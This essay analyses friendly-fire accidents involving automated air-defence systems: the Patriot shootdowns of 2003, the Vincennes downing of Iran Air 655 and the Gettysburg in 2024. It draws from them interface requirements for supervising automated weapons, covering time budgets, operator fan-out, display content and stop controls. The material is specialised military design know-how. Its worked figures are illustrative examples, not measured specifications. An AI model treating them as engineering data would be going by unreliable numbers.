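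Whether the crew could have waited depends on how long they had to decide. The British inquiry puts this at about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different starting points, but the difference matters to a designer because a crew could call a neighbouring battery in a minute but not in ten seconds. The British board had witness statements from both countries, so its figure is probably more reliable. Its published summary does not state the battery's firing mode. It describes the crew as launching the missile, while Hawley's account suggests that automatic mode was normal at the time.

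### The order that fired at a Hornet

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted targets checked again before Patriot engaged them. They left the system in automatic mode but switched the launchers to standby, so that no missile could be fired until someone returned a launcher to ready. Patriot's response to a track it classified as a threat then depended on both the system's mode and the launchers' status.

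| Firing mode | Launchers in standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Waits for an operator's consent |
| Automatic | No launch | Fires unless an operator stops it |

While the launchers are in standby, both modes have the same result, so a crew can forget which mode is on without anything going wrong. The modes differ only when the launchers become ready, which is when a mistake is most dangerous.

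About a week and a half later, a battery reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software's part in military accidents, Patriot radars that were close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks. To prepare for an engagement, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the predicted target, found no missile, and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, killing the pilot.

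An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not ended the engagement after launch. Hawley thinks the reprimand was unwarranted and that the board was clearly judging in hindsight. He doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. Commanders had added the standby step as a safeguard, but in automatic mode it meant that an order to get ready triggered a launch.

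Between these two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile, but nobody was hurt. A false identification can therefore endanger the system's operators even if they never fire.

### What the Vincennes's displays showed

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the ship was in a tight turn with one of its guns jammed. After the attack on the Stark the previous year, the Navy had reminded captains in the Gulf that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first.

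The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares what the crew reported with the data on tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system. Aegis tracks aircraft and ships and helps the crew engage them.

| | What the data showed | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing, and above 13,000 feet when the ship fired | Falling by 1,000 feet per mile |
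| IFF reply | Mode III from the Airbus; a single Mode II reply of uncertain origin | Mode II, so an F-14 |
| Path | Inside a 20-mile-wide commercial air corridor, 3 or 4 miles from its centre | Veering off its route into an attack profile |

The tactical information coordinator, a sailor, repeatedly reported over the ship's command circuit that the aircraft was descending. The readout at his position would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air defence accepted the report and passed it on without looking at the readout in front of him. The captain, Will Rogers, had set his display to show the gunboats and relied on spoken reports about aircraft. The large screens that the senior officers shared could not show altitude in real time.

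A single check of the aircraft's altitude would have exposed the mistake. The coordinator estimated that the aircraft had reached 11,000 feet before it began to descend, at a range of 12 to 15 miles. If it had then lost 1,000 feet a mile, it would have been at 8,000 feet or lower at a range of nine miles, at least 5,000 feet below its true altitude. But only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire.

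The wrong identification seems to have occurred because the range setting on the IFF equipment did not follow the target automatically. An operator had set the equipment to query the area around Bandar Abbas, the joint military and civilian airfield from which the Airbus took off. He had to change the range by hand to keep querying the Airbus as it flew away. The investigators thought the equipment might instead have picked up a military aircraft on the ground, in which case the operator read a genuine reply correctly but attributed it to the wrong aircraft.

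Nobody has fully explained the crew's report that the Airbus was descending. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress reject information that does not fit the event they expect. *Machine Failing* gives two other explanations. One is that the crew mistook the falling range for a falling altitude. The other is that Aegis automatically changed the Airbus's track number from 4474 to 4131, then gave 4474 to an American jet that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who then asked about track 4474 would have received accurate figures for the jet, which was descending. Stress training might reduce scenario fulfilment, but it would do little about a track number that changes without an alert.

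A clearer display might also have prevented the error. In the 1970s, Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had pressed for an indicator of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. RCA did not include one, so during combat operators had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads or on paper.

The two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about whether the altitude report mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought it "may have been pivotal" and censured the air-defence officer for passing it on unchecked. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft had left a military airfield, was flying straight at the ship and had not answered warnings. The defence secretary had the censure withdrawn. If Crowe was right, a perfect altitude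 display would not have saved the airliner, because Rogers would still have faced an unidentified aircraft with less than a minute to decide.

### The Gettysburg in 2024

Thirty-six years later, in December 2024, another Aegis cruiser made a similar mistake. The Gettysburg fired on two Super Hornets during a Houthi drone and missile attack, hours after the strike group's first raid on Yemen. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* summarises the Navy's investigation. The ship's IFF had failed intermittently, and its data link with other units had dropped out several times in the preceding days and hours. The watch team did not know that the IFF was down, and a crew in that position can take the lack of a friendly reply as a sign of an enemy.

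Other sources of information were also weak that night. The cruiser had restricted its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar plane overhead had radar trouble. Crew members disagreed about what they were shooting at, and calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. The two aviators in the first jet ejected before the missile hit. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The Navy has a codeword for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but commanders recognised the danger too late to use it, according to Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*.

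U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser Gettysburg, meaning that people did not press their doubts hard enough. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had not helped to plan the raid. The investigators still held its captain responsible and judged his decision "neither responsible nor prudent". A more careful captain could have prevented the shootdown, but the ship's display would still have been defective. The Navy found the IFF problem on other ships too, and has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults.

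### Separating the causes

#### Automation bias

The clearest example is the Tornado shootdown, in which the crew that fired accepted the computer's label. The Vincennes's crew made almost the opposite mistake by relying on one another instead of the accurate data on their consoles. A designer who responded to the Vincennes by teaching crews to distrust their displays would make accidents like it more likely.

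The Patriot crews' trust was reasonable given the evidence they had. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defence, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas it was defending, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days. The two wrongful shootdowns amount to one per 20,500 sorties, a rate that would look excellent in a specification.

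The figure is very different for operators, because two of the 11 engagements by American Patriots, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. Attackers were so rare that even very rare errors made up a large share of the alarms. Some labels were also more reliable than others. Nine of the ten tracks that crews engaged as ballistic missiles were real, but the only track they engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado.

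Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but training did not cover the results, so crews had no opportunity to learn about the problem. Hawley quotes the prevailing attitude as "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". In this case the Army had taught its operators automation bias, so selecting more sceptical people would not have removed it.

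#### Lapses of attention

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The figures from 2003 support his description. If all 40 American batteries stood watch for the full 30 days, they were on watch for a total of 28,800 hours. There were 11 engagements, or one for every 2,600 hours, which is about 109 days of continuous watch at a single battery. Most crews would have gone through the whole war without an engagement.

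Even so, inattention does not explain the shootdowns. Both Patriot crews noticed the track and responded to it, and the Vincennes's crew were watching the Airbus intently. Vane asked Hawley's team to study vigilance, but the team blamed how the Army had automated the system and trained its operators. Long, quiet watches probably did harm by leaving operators with a poorer understanding of what was in the sky. An operator who has had little to do for hours has to build that understanding from nothing in the minute of panic.

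#### Confusion about the active mode

In the clearest case, the loss of the Hornet, the tactical director was mistaken about the state of his own weapon. He could have been alert, sceptical and well informed about the target and still have given the same order. The Vincennes's IFF operator may have made a related error about where his equipment was pointing. In both cases the equipment worked as it was set to, so a monitor that looks for malfunctions would have found nothing wrong.

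#### Skill loss

Operators who rarely control a system by hand become slower to notice trouble and take over. Hawley reports that this is already a significant problem among pilots who rely too heavily on automatic flight controls. Refresher sessions can restore lost skills, but they do little for operators who never acquired these skills, as was the case for many Patriot operators. After 1991 the Army gave Patriot crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. An Army board criticised the training for "rote drills", which prepared crews to carry out a procedure but not to recognise when it did not apply.

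An experienced team can also lose skill when its members change places, as happened on the Vincennes. Rogers moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him and filled that officer's old position with an inexperienced one. Crist concluded that this removed a second check on reports from the consoles, although he accepted that Rogers could not have foreseen it.

#### Pressure to act

People can make this kind of mistake without automation. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes commanding an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to shoot, but they fired on the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. Several reports had seemed to support each other, as on the Vincennes, where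 three other crew members backed the claim that the aircraft was descending. Investigators could not establish that the three had reached that conclusion independently.

Pressure also changes how operators respond to doubt. A crew that expects an attack and may have seconds to live tends to treat missing information as a sign of hostile intent. On the Vincennes, an officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the room questioned the F-14 label.

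### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can show how often operators accept bad advice, which accidents cannot, because experimenters control when the advice is wrong. Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* describes a 2006 study by the engineer Mary Cummings of an interface for supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight and assigning them to targets. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who worked by approving its solutions were significantly less accurate. Sharkey gives no sample size or error rates, so his account supports the direction of the effect but not its size. The finding still matters for design because these operators had to consent, and requiring consent does not guarantee that anyone has looked for a reason to refuse.

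Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. If the pattern holds for operators, a short introductory course could leave them more prone to over-reliance than no course at all.

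It is a large assumption that laboratory results from members of the public apply to trained operators. The public participants have not drilled for years, and they have no crew around them and face no incoming missile. Trained operators know how their equipment tends to behave, which should help them. But they also work under commanders who may reward speed, and they see far fewer errors. An experimenter has to make the advice wrong fairly often to get a usable result, whereas a Patriot crew might see thousands of correctly classified aircraft before the first mistake. That experience builds trust, so laboratory experiments could understate the problem.

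The best evidence on trained crews comes from the Army's 2006 trial of new Patriot software meant to correct the faults of 2003. Hawley, who took part in the evaluation, reported that friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". He had warned beforehand that the unit's training was going badly, so the trial could not separate the effect of the software from that of the training. The trial still shows that soldiers with professional training make the same kinds of error as the crews of 2003 when no lives are at risk.

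### Is supervision in seconds real?

Noel Sharkey, who chairs a group of academics that campaigns for arms control of robots, considers it unacceptable to give supervisors only a short time to veto an attack. He argues that time pressure forces people into fast, automatic thinking, which suppresses doubt and favours whatever the computer suggests. A veto also makes attack the default, which he says undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians. The Patriot shootdowns, which he cites as errors caused by a demand for fast vetoes, fit that description poorly. The crew that shot down the Tornado launched the missile themselves, and the tactical director in the Hornet case did not realise that he had started an engagement. The shootdowns are better evidence for his wider claim that a minute is not enough time for careful judgement.

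Hawley, who has much closer experience, is nearly as pessimistic. He writes that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, and he is no longer sure what adequate training would be. He calls expecting people to supervise such a system reliably, in many respects, "an unreasonable performance expectation". He has seen officials treat the requirement for human control as met with little more than "a warm body" at the console.

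*Machine Failing* adds that much of the outcome is determined before a crew starts using the system. Developers settle the design early and don't consult operators until changes are expensive. The official report on the Vincennes mentions Rogers, the ship's captain, more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, which developed its Aegis combat system.

The Defense Science Board took the opposing view, that operators failed because the Army gave them a poor system and poor preparation, both of which it can change. It found that Patriot's automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not a war in which friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by 4,000 to 1, and it called for more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. Even Hawley would keep automatic modes, because a large missile attack could overwhelm people who had to approve every shot. He would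 allow them if users accept that the system makes mistakes, crews practise on difficult cases, and developers let operators try the design while it can still change.

The Army adopted part of this programme. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a new setting, Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. Weapon Safe replaced the improvised use of standby. Trainers also began to include incidents like those of 2003 and taught crews how to question the computer's classification.

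The Army mostly did not make the harder changes. Hawley's team successfully demonstrated a course built on deliberate practice with expert instructors. Units could then get the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method. It also kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient. The Pentagon's head of operational testing concluded that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017 Hawley reported that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

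This record is evidence against the idea that a new control setting and some extra lessons are enough. The Army never tried thorough training, better displays and restricted automatic modes together, so the claim that the combination would work remains untested.

It is hard to judge in a minute of combat whether an aircraft is hostile, but checking whether it is climbing or descending takes one glance at the right number. Supervision under time pressure is therefore most credible when designers and commanders have reduced it to a few simple checks, using evidence that the computer has not already taken into account. The crew that shot down the Tornado had time for such a check but no independent source to consult. With ten seconds or less, a supervisor may not have time for even a simple check.

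A supervisor who intervenes is not necessarily helping. Suppose Patriot makes 110 engagements with the same mix of targets as in 2003: 90 missiles and 20 friendly aircraft. A crew that approves every engagement saves none of the aircraft. A nervous crew that stops 30 per cent of engagements regardless of the target saves six aircraft but lets 27 missiles through. A skilled crew that stops half of the wrongful engagements and 5 per cent of the correct ones saves ten aircraft and lets four or five missiles through. The first two crews are supervisors in name only, because neither stops a larger share of wrongful engagements than of correct ones. A programme that claims credit for its operators in a hazard calculation should have to show that trained crews do stop a larger share of the wrongful ones.

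Stricter limits on automatic modes can make human control real, but they can also keep a system from responding in time. After the Hornet's loss, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask, so Hawley judged that the decision took Patriot out of the fight. The batteries fired at no more friendly aircraft during the war. Iraq also had no more ballistic missiles to fire at them, so it is unknown how many people would have died because of the restriction.

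## Writing the interface requirements

An interface specification should start with the time budget, which is how long an operator has to approve or stop an engagement. This budget determines which decisions a person can make during an attack and which ones commanders have to make beforehand.

### Working out the time budget

In an invented example, a ship's radar detects a missile 15 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second. The ship has to destroy it before it comes within 2 kilometres, so the defence has the time the missile takes to cover 13 kilometres, which is 43 seconds. The radar needs 6 seconds to establish a reliable track, and the ship's interceptor needs 5 seconds to launch and reach the missile. The operator has what remains:

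(15,000 − 2,000) / 300 − 6 − 5 = 32 seconds

A missile twice as fast would leave the operator about 11 seconds, a third as long, because tracking and launch would still take 11 seconds.

The team then compares this figure with the time a proper check takes. Suppose trained operators need 12 seconds: 2 to notice the alert, 6 to compare the track with a source the classifier has not used, 2 to decide and 2 to operate the control. If a single missile approaches at 300 metres a second, the operator has ample time to check it before consenting. If eight arrive together, the operator has 4 seconds for each, and could still press "approve" eight times, but without completing the checks. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a United States paper for the UN talks, acknowledges that someone who is "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises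 little if any judgement.

Switching from consent to veto means that the ship fires at unchecked tracks instead of letting them through, but it does not make checking any faster. The operator can properly check only two of the eight tracks in 32 seconds, so a veto is useful mainly if the console picks out the most doubtful ones, such as a track that is climbing or flying much more slowly than the rest. The operator could also consent to the whole group at once and exclude individual tracks. This is quicker, but the approval would include any friendly aircraft among the missiles unless somebody noticed it.

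When the time available is too short for a single check, people have to make the decision before they activate the weapon. They can limit the directions, heights and speeds at which it may fire, and how long it stays in automatic mode. An operator might still stop an obvious mistake, but the safety case should not rely on that.

| Attack | Time for the operator | Proper checks possible | Suitable arrangement |
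|---|---|---|---|
| One missile at 300 m/s | 32 s | 1 of 1 | Consent |
| Eight missiles at 300 m/s, together | 32 s, or 4 s each | 2 of 8 | Veto, with doubtful tracks marked |
| One missile at 600 m/s | 11 s | None | Decision before activation |

The interval between missiles matters as much as their number. One operator could check all eight missiles if they arrived 15 seconds apart. A requirement to handle "multiple targets" is therefore too vague, and the specification should give the number of targets, their speed and the interval between them.

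The 12 seconds should also be the time a slow operator needs. If one operator in 20 takes 20 seconds or more, a design based on the average will regularly fail those operators. Response times also depend on what people were doing before the alert. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review of research on automated cars, distinguishes the time a driver needs to take over from the time the car allows. It relates the two to takeover quality only in qualitative terms, as a foundation for further research. A weapons team therefore can't take a safe minimum from research on cars and has to measure its own operators.

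Existing weapons may not leave enough time. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, says that Patriot operators had 10 seconds to veto in 2003. One check in this example takes longer than that, although estimates for the crew that shot down the Tornado differ.

Designers can sometimes give operators more time. If the console displays a provisional track after 2 seconds, while the radar is still confirming it, operators gain 4 seconds but will also see more false tracks. Automating routine work can also leave them more time to understand the wider situation, according to the paper from the United States.

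### How many systems one person can supervise

The same reasoning applies to an operator who supervises several drones or boats. Researchers call the number of robots that one person can manage the "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work without attention. A basic version of the formula is:

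fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a patrol boat can work alone for 120 seconds, and each interaction takes the operator 30 seconds. While the first boat works alone, the operator has time to attend to four others, so the fan-out is 120/30 + 1 = 5.

This assumes the operator can move between boats instantly. In practice, each boat has to wait while the operator finds it on the display and works out what it has been doing. If that takes 10 seconds, each boat occupies the operator for 40 seconds and the fan-out falls to 120/40 + 1 = 4.

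Even four boats are too many if they need attention at unpredictable times. The formula leaves the operator no spare time for when two boats need help at once. In a standard queueing model with random timing, when one of the four boats needed attention, the operator would already be busy with another about two times in three. With two boats, this would happen one time in four.

The formula also depends on how long the operator thinks a boat can be left alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the time a robot can operate by itself from the time a person thinks it can. It found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots people manage. A robot's ability sets the upper limit on that number, and people fall further below that limit as the gap between their estimate and the robot's ability grows.

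In the patrol example, an operator who checks each boat after 60 seconds, in case it is in trouble, can manage 60/40 + 1 = 2.5 boats, so two in practice. An operator who leaves each boat for 240 seconds appears to have time for seven, but every boat then spends two minutes in a situation it can't handle. A countdown of how long each boat can safely continue alone would reduce both errors. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) likewise treats free time as depending on both the robot's autonomy and the interface. A fan-out measured on one console may therefore not hold on another.

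Armed forces want each operator to supervise many more machines. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical operations, the American military research agency DARPA described at least one operator per aircraft as the usual arrangement for military drones. In one programme, DARPA demonstrated a single commander supervising several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or GPS. In another, it considered teams of up to 250 air and ground robots. If one person supervised 250 robots individually, with 40 seconds per interaction, each robot would have to work alone for 249 × 40 seconds, or about two and three-quarter hours, between interactions.

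*GURU* proposes moving people from continuous piloting to setting the mission's aims and limits, handling exceptions and giving authorisation. This works for routes and formations, because the commander can direct the team as a group, but it does not remove the limit on authorising attacks. A boat that can patrol alone for two minutes may have a neglect time of nearly zero once it finds a possible target, and the formula then gives a fan-out of one.

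A requirement for armed boats should therefore give separate figures for patrolling and attacking. For example, it could allow one operator to supervise four boats on patrol, provided that:

- a boat that finds a possible target holds fire until the operator has opened its display and given consent;
- the other three boats need no input for at least 60 seconds after that;
- if a second boat finds a target during that time, it also holds fire, and the console displays how long it can wait.

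These conditions suit boats that have time to wait. If each boat had to defend a crewed ship against a fast missile, the operator's queue would be too slow, and commanders would have to assign more operators or authorise the defence beforehand.

### What the operator needs to see

To use those seconds well, the operator needs what human-factors engineers call situation awareness. The standard definition, which Puscas quotes, has three levels: perceiving what is present, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. For an aircraft near a warship, this could mean noticing its altitude, understanding that it is climbing along an airway and predicting that it will pass overhead. An error in the altitude can make both the understanding and the prediction wrong.

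The operator needs similar awareness of the weapon itself. *Ch3 Automation*, from the American aviation regulator, the FAA, sets minimum requirements for automated systems. They include telling the user the system's mode, intent, function and output, and reporting when the system fails or degrades. A weapon's console also has to show the evidence for a target and the condition of the link. The table gives an example of each item for a ship's missile launcher.

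| Item | What it helps the operator to do | Example of the display |
|---|---|---|
| Active mode | Understand | Automatic: will fire unless stopped |
| Next action and its timing | Predict | Launch against track 3 in 14 seconds |
| Reason for the classification | Understand | Speed and heading match a missile; no friendly reply |
| Confidence | Understand | Correct in 9 of 10 similar trial cases |
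| Age of the data | Perceive | Last radar update 4 seconds ago |
| Link health | Perceive | Launcher last acknowledged 1 second ago |
| Armed fallback | Predict | If the radar fails: hold fire |

#### Mode, next action and fallback

Showing operators the effect of a mode is more useful than showing its name. The word "automatic" would not have shown the Patriot tactical director that readying the launchers would let them fire. A better display would combine the mode with the launchers' status and show the result: "Making launchers ready will permit automatic firing".

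The operating mode has to be visible all the time. MIL-STD-1472, the Pentagon's human-engineering standard, is less strict. Intertek Inform's *MIL-STD-1472 Revision H* (2020) lists revision H as the current edition. Astro UXDS's *MIL-STD-1472 Compliance* (2022) reproduces the standard's section on information systems, which requires that users be able to see the operating mode "either automatically or by request as needed". An interface that shows the mode only on a separate page could therefore comply. But an operator who is wrong about the mode has no reason to open that page, so a weapon's specification should rule out showing the mode only on request.

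Research on cars suggests that mode displays matter most when a system automates much of a task but not all of it. Puscas cites preliminary studies that found a particularly vulnerable range between partial and high automation, where drivers crash because they think the car is more automated than it is at that moment. A weapon that tracks and aims by itself but needs consent to fire could cause the same confusion. Its operator might not give consent because they expect it to fire by itself.

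The interface should show the armed fallback next to the mode because the fallback can change during a mission, such as when a drone gets close enough to continue its attack without a link. An operator who can see which fallback is armed can decide whether to confirm the target again while the link still works.

#### Evidence, confidence and age

When a console gives the reason for a classification, it should list the evidence the computer has already used separately from the evidence it has not. Such a console could have shown the crew that shot down the Tornado that the computer had already used the missing IFF reply, and pointed them to another source, such as a neighbouring unit's track.

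The display can show the result of trials under similar conditions instead of the classifier's own confidence score. It can show "not known" when a fault or unfamiliar weather makes those trials a poor guide. A number with two decimal places would suggest a precision the classifier does not have. The standard likewise limits displayed information to the precision users need for their decisions.

The age of the data matters because a display that has stopped updating can look like one where nothing is happening. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second moves 1.2 kilometres in 4 seconds without an update. The console could draw a circle around the missile's last known position and expand it until the next update arrives. It should also show the health of the link in both directions.

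Some of the standard's rules are directly relevant to the accidents. It requires consoles to present information so that users don't have to compute or convert it, which the Vincennes's crew had to do with the Airbus's altitude. It also limits values that people must read reliably to one update a second, but requires three or four updates a second for values they use to judge a rate of change. One altitude figure cannot meet both rules. The simplest solution is to show the altitude as a slowly updating number, with a separate arrow to show whether the aircraft is climbing or descending.

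#### Keeping the display readable

Mode, link health and the armed fallback apply to the whole launcher, while the other four items apply to each track, so eight tracks produce 3 + 4 × 8 = 35 items. Nobody can read them all in 32 seconds. The console should keep the three launcher items in fixed positions, show each track's next action, and bring up further details for the tracks that look doubtful.

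Puscas reports that many experts in cognitive systems engineering believe that a well-designed interface only hides complexity from users and cannot reduce it to manageable levels. If a console shows only two of eight tracks, the operator has to rely on the rules that chose them. The specification should therefore include those rules, and the operator should be able to open any hidden track with one action.

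The standard also limits how designers attract the operator's attention. They should use flashing only for mission-critical events, and never flash text that someone has to read. They must not rely on colour to attract attention outside the best part of the operator's field of view. A mode label that turns red at the edge of a wide console would therefore need a sound or a flashing symbol beside it. At watch handover, the console must show the status of the alarms, so the new crew would see if someone had silenced one.

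A good display can't by itself keep an operator alert through an uneventful watch. Puscas describes suggestions from Britain's Ministry of Defence that interfaces keep operators mentally engaged by asking them to search for defined objects or explore boundaries and anomalies. Mica Endsley, an expert she interviewed, stressed that operators need meaningful tasks. Checking a real but ambiguous track against another sensor would qualify, but pressing a button every ten minutes to prove that one is awake probably would not.

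### How much explanation fits in the time

A longer explanation may help an operator detect a wrong classification, but reading it takes time that the operator could spend on another track. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers ships that people supervise from shore, describes problems with both too much information and too little. Sensor data may arrive too fast and in too great a volume for remote operators to process, and they may miss the narrow window for retaking control. But if they can't see the system's status or the reasons for its decisions, their workload can rise and they may trust the system less.

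The evidence in that review supports a balance but does not establish where it lies, so a team has to measure it for its own console. For example, one track in an attack might be a friendly aircraft that the weapon has misclassified, and the operator does not know which track it is. With a short label, a check takes 6 seconds and detects the error half the time. With a fuller explanation, it takes 12 seconds and detects the error 80 per cent of the time. The operator has 32 seconds and checks tracks in random order.

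| Tracks in the attack | Chance of finding the error with short labels | Chance with fuller explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 50% | 53% |
| 4 | 50% | 40% |
| 8 | 31% | 20% |

The fuller explanation is better for up to three tracks and worse for four or more, because the operator has time to read only two explanations. With eight tracks, the operator has a 25 per cent chance of opening the right one and then an 80 per cent chance of seeing the error, so the overall chance is 20 per cent.

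Better sorting would help more than either display. Suppose the console marked two doubtful tracks, and the misclassified aircraft was one of them 70 per cent of the time. An operator with fuller explanations would then find it in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 per cent of attacks. A wrong label can have a high confidence score, so the console should also mark tracks where two sensors disagree or a source of evidence is missing. Puscas describes one approach in which the system prompts the operator when it needs input or cannot determine an answer.

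A console could shorten its explanations automatically as the number of tracks grows, but this might change the layout just as the operator comes under pressure. The standard requires recurring information to stay in consistent positions, so the console should remove detail without moving what remains.

For critical systems such as fire control, the standard allows the computer up to 2 seconds to answer a simple inquiry and 10 seconds to answer a complex one that needs rarely used calculations. An explanation generated on request might count as complex, so it could take 10 seconds, nearly a third of the operator's time, and still comply. The team should have the computer generate the explanation as soon as the track appears, or leave it out during an attack.

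Most explanations are more useful before or after an engagement than during it. Puscas distinguishes explainability, which looks back at what a system did, from transparency, which lets the operator understand what it is doing in real time. She considers transparency arguably more valuable during operations, while explanations can improve later reviews and the operator's mental model of the system. For example, a crew that has replayed 50 misclassifications in training may recognise the next one from a short label.

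### Controls for stopping, arming and resuming

An operator who decides that an engagement is wrong should be able to stop it with one action. The control should be physical and work the same way in every mode, so that nobody has to find the right menu. It should not be a toggle, and pressing it repeatedly should have the same effect as pressing it once. NASA warns in its requirements for crewed spacecraft that slow responses can lead people to repeat an input, and an anxious operator who pressed a toggle twice would stop the weapon and then restart it.

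#### Exceptions to the confirmation rules

Some general software design rules are unsuitable for a stop control. MIL-STD-1472 requires that a user be able to stop a control process at any point in a sequence. But it also requires confirmation before an abort that would discard entries or changes, and before an entry with irreversible or potentially destructive consequences. On a literal reading, a stop command that cancelled an engagement plan could trigger a confirmation prompt, and the weapon would keep firing while the operator answered. The specification should exempt the stop control from the confirmation rules and require the system to save the plan automatically.

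Confirmation is appropriate for arming the weapon or resuming fire. A second click on the same spot soon becomes a habit, so the confirming step should differ from the first. For instance, the operator could turn a key and then select the sector in which the weapon may fire, while the console displays what the weapon will do next. The standard allows users to accept default values with a single keystroke, which saves time on an ordinary form. But a consent screen should have no default answer, because a default would make approval the easiest response to an alert.

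Resuming must not take too long either. If an operator stops the gun by mistake while a missile is approaching, a ten-second restart could be fatal. In the 32-second example, the team might allow 3 seconds for resuming and require the console to sound an alarm if the gun is on hold while a threat is in range.

#### A stop path that works when the software does not

If the stop command passes through the main software, it may fail when that software does. On a crewed ship, a separate switch and cable can cut power to the firing circuit even if the console has frozen. The guide to human–machine teaming by MITRE (2018), an American research organisation, includes multiple recovery paths that avoid a common source of failure, as well as the operator's privilege over system control. An independent stop path needs its own power supply as well as its own wiring.

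The operator of an uncrewed weapon has to stop it by radio, so the team must choose what the weapon does when it receives no signal. If the operator's station sends a stop command, a jammer that blocks the command leaves the weapon active. If the station instead sends a continuous signal that permits firing, the weapon holds fire as soon as the signal ends, so a jammer can disarm it. The permission signal therefore suits a boat that nobody depends on for protection, but not a vessel that provides the only defence for others nearby.

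#### Proof that the command took effect

After pressing stop, the operator needs to know whether the weapon has stopped. The console should show separately whether the command was sent, whether the weapon received it, and whether the weapon carried it out. Only the last matters for safety, and a sensor on the firing circuit or the barrel should confirm it. If the console shows "stopped" as soon as someone presses the button, a broken cable could leave the crew believing the weapon has stopped when it hasn't.

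NASA requires its systems to give a positive indication of crew commands within set times, and explains that a response within 0.1 seconds feels instantaneous. The Pentagon's standard also allows 0.1 seconds between pressing a key and a response such as a click. These limits apply to the console, so a system could meet them while its gun kept firing for several seconds. The specification needs a separate limit for the gun. If a gun with the Phalanx's rate of fire must stop within 0.2 seconds of the command, it can fire at most 15 more rounds. If the sensor does not confirm the stop within half a second, the console should sound an alarm and direct the operator to the independent switch.

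A supplier's claim to comply with MIL-STD-1472 may cover none of this. The supplier of Astro UXDS, a set of interface components for space applications, checked version 7 against the standard and marked many items as compliant. It marked the response times for critical systems, and the rule on stopping a process at any point, as not applicable, explaining that many such items are the responsibility of whoever builds the finished application. That is reasonable for a supplier of interface components, but a programme that buys compliant components still has to measure the complete console with the weapon attached.

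### Making "readily understandable" measurable

The Pentagon's directive requires an interface that is "readily understandable to trained operators". Puscas warns that people can misread this phrase as a demand for simplicity, and quotes an expert who said that details such as colour and font size are "not the place to start". A manufacturer who misreads it might use larger text, fewer symbols and a cleaner layout. But a console with three large icons may be easy to read and still omit information the operator needs to notice a mistake.

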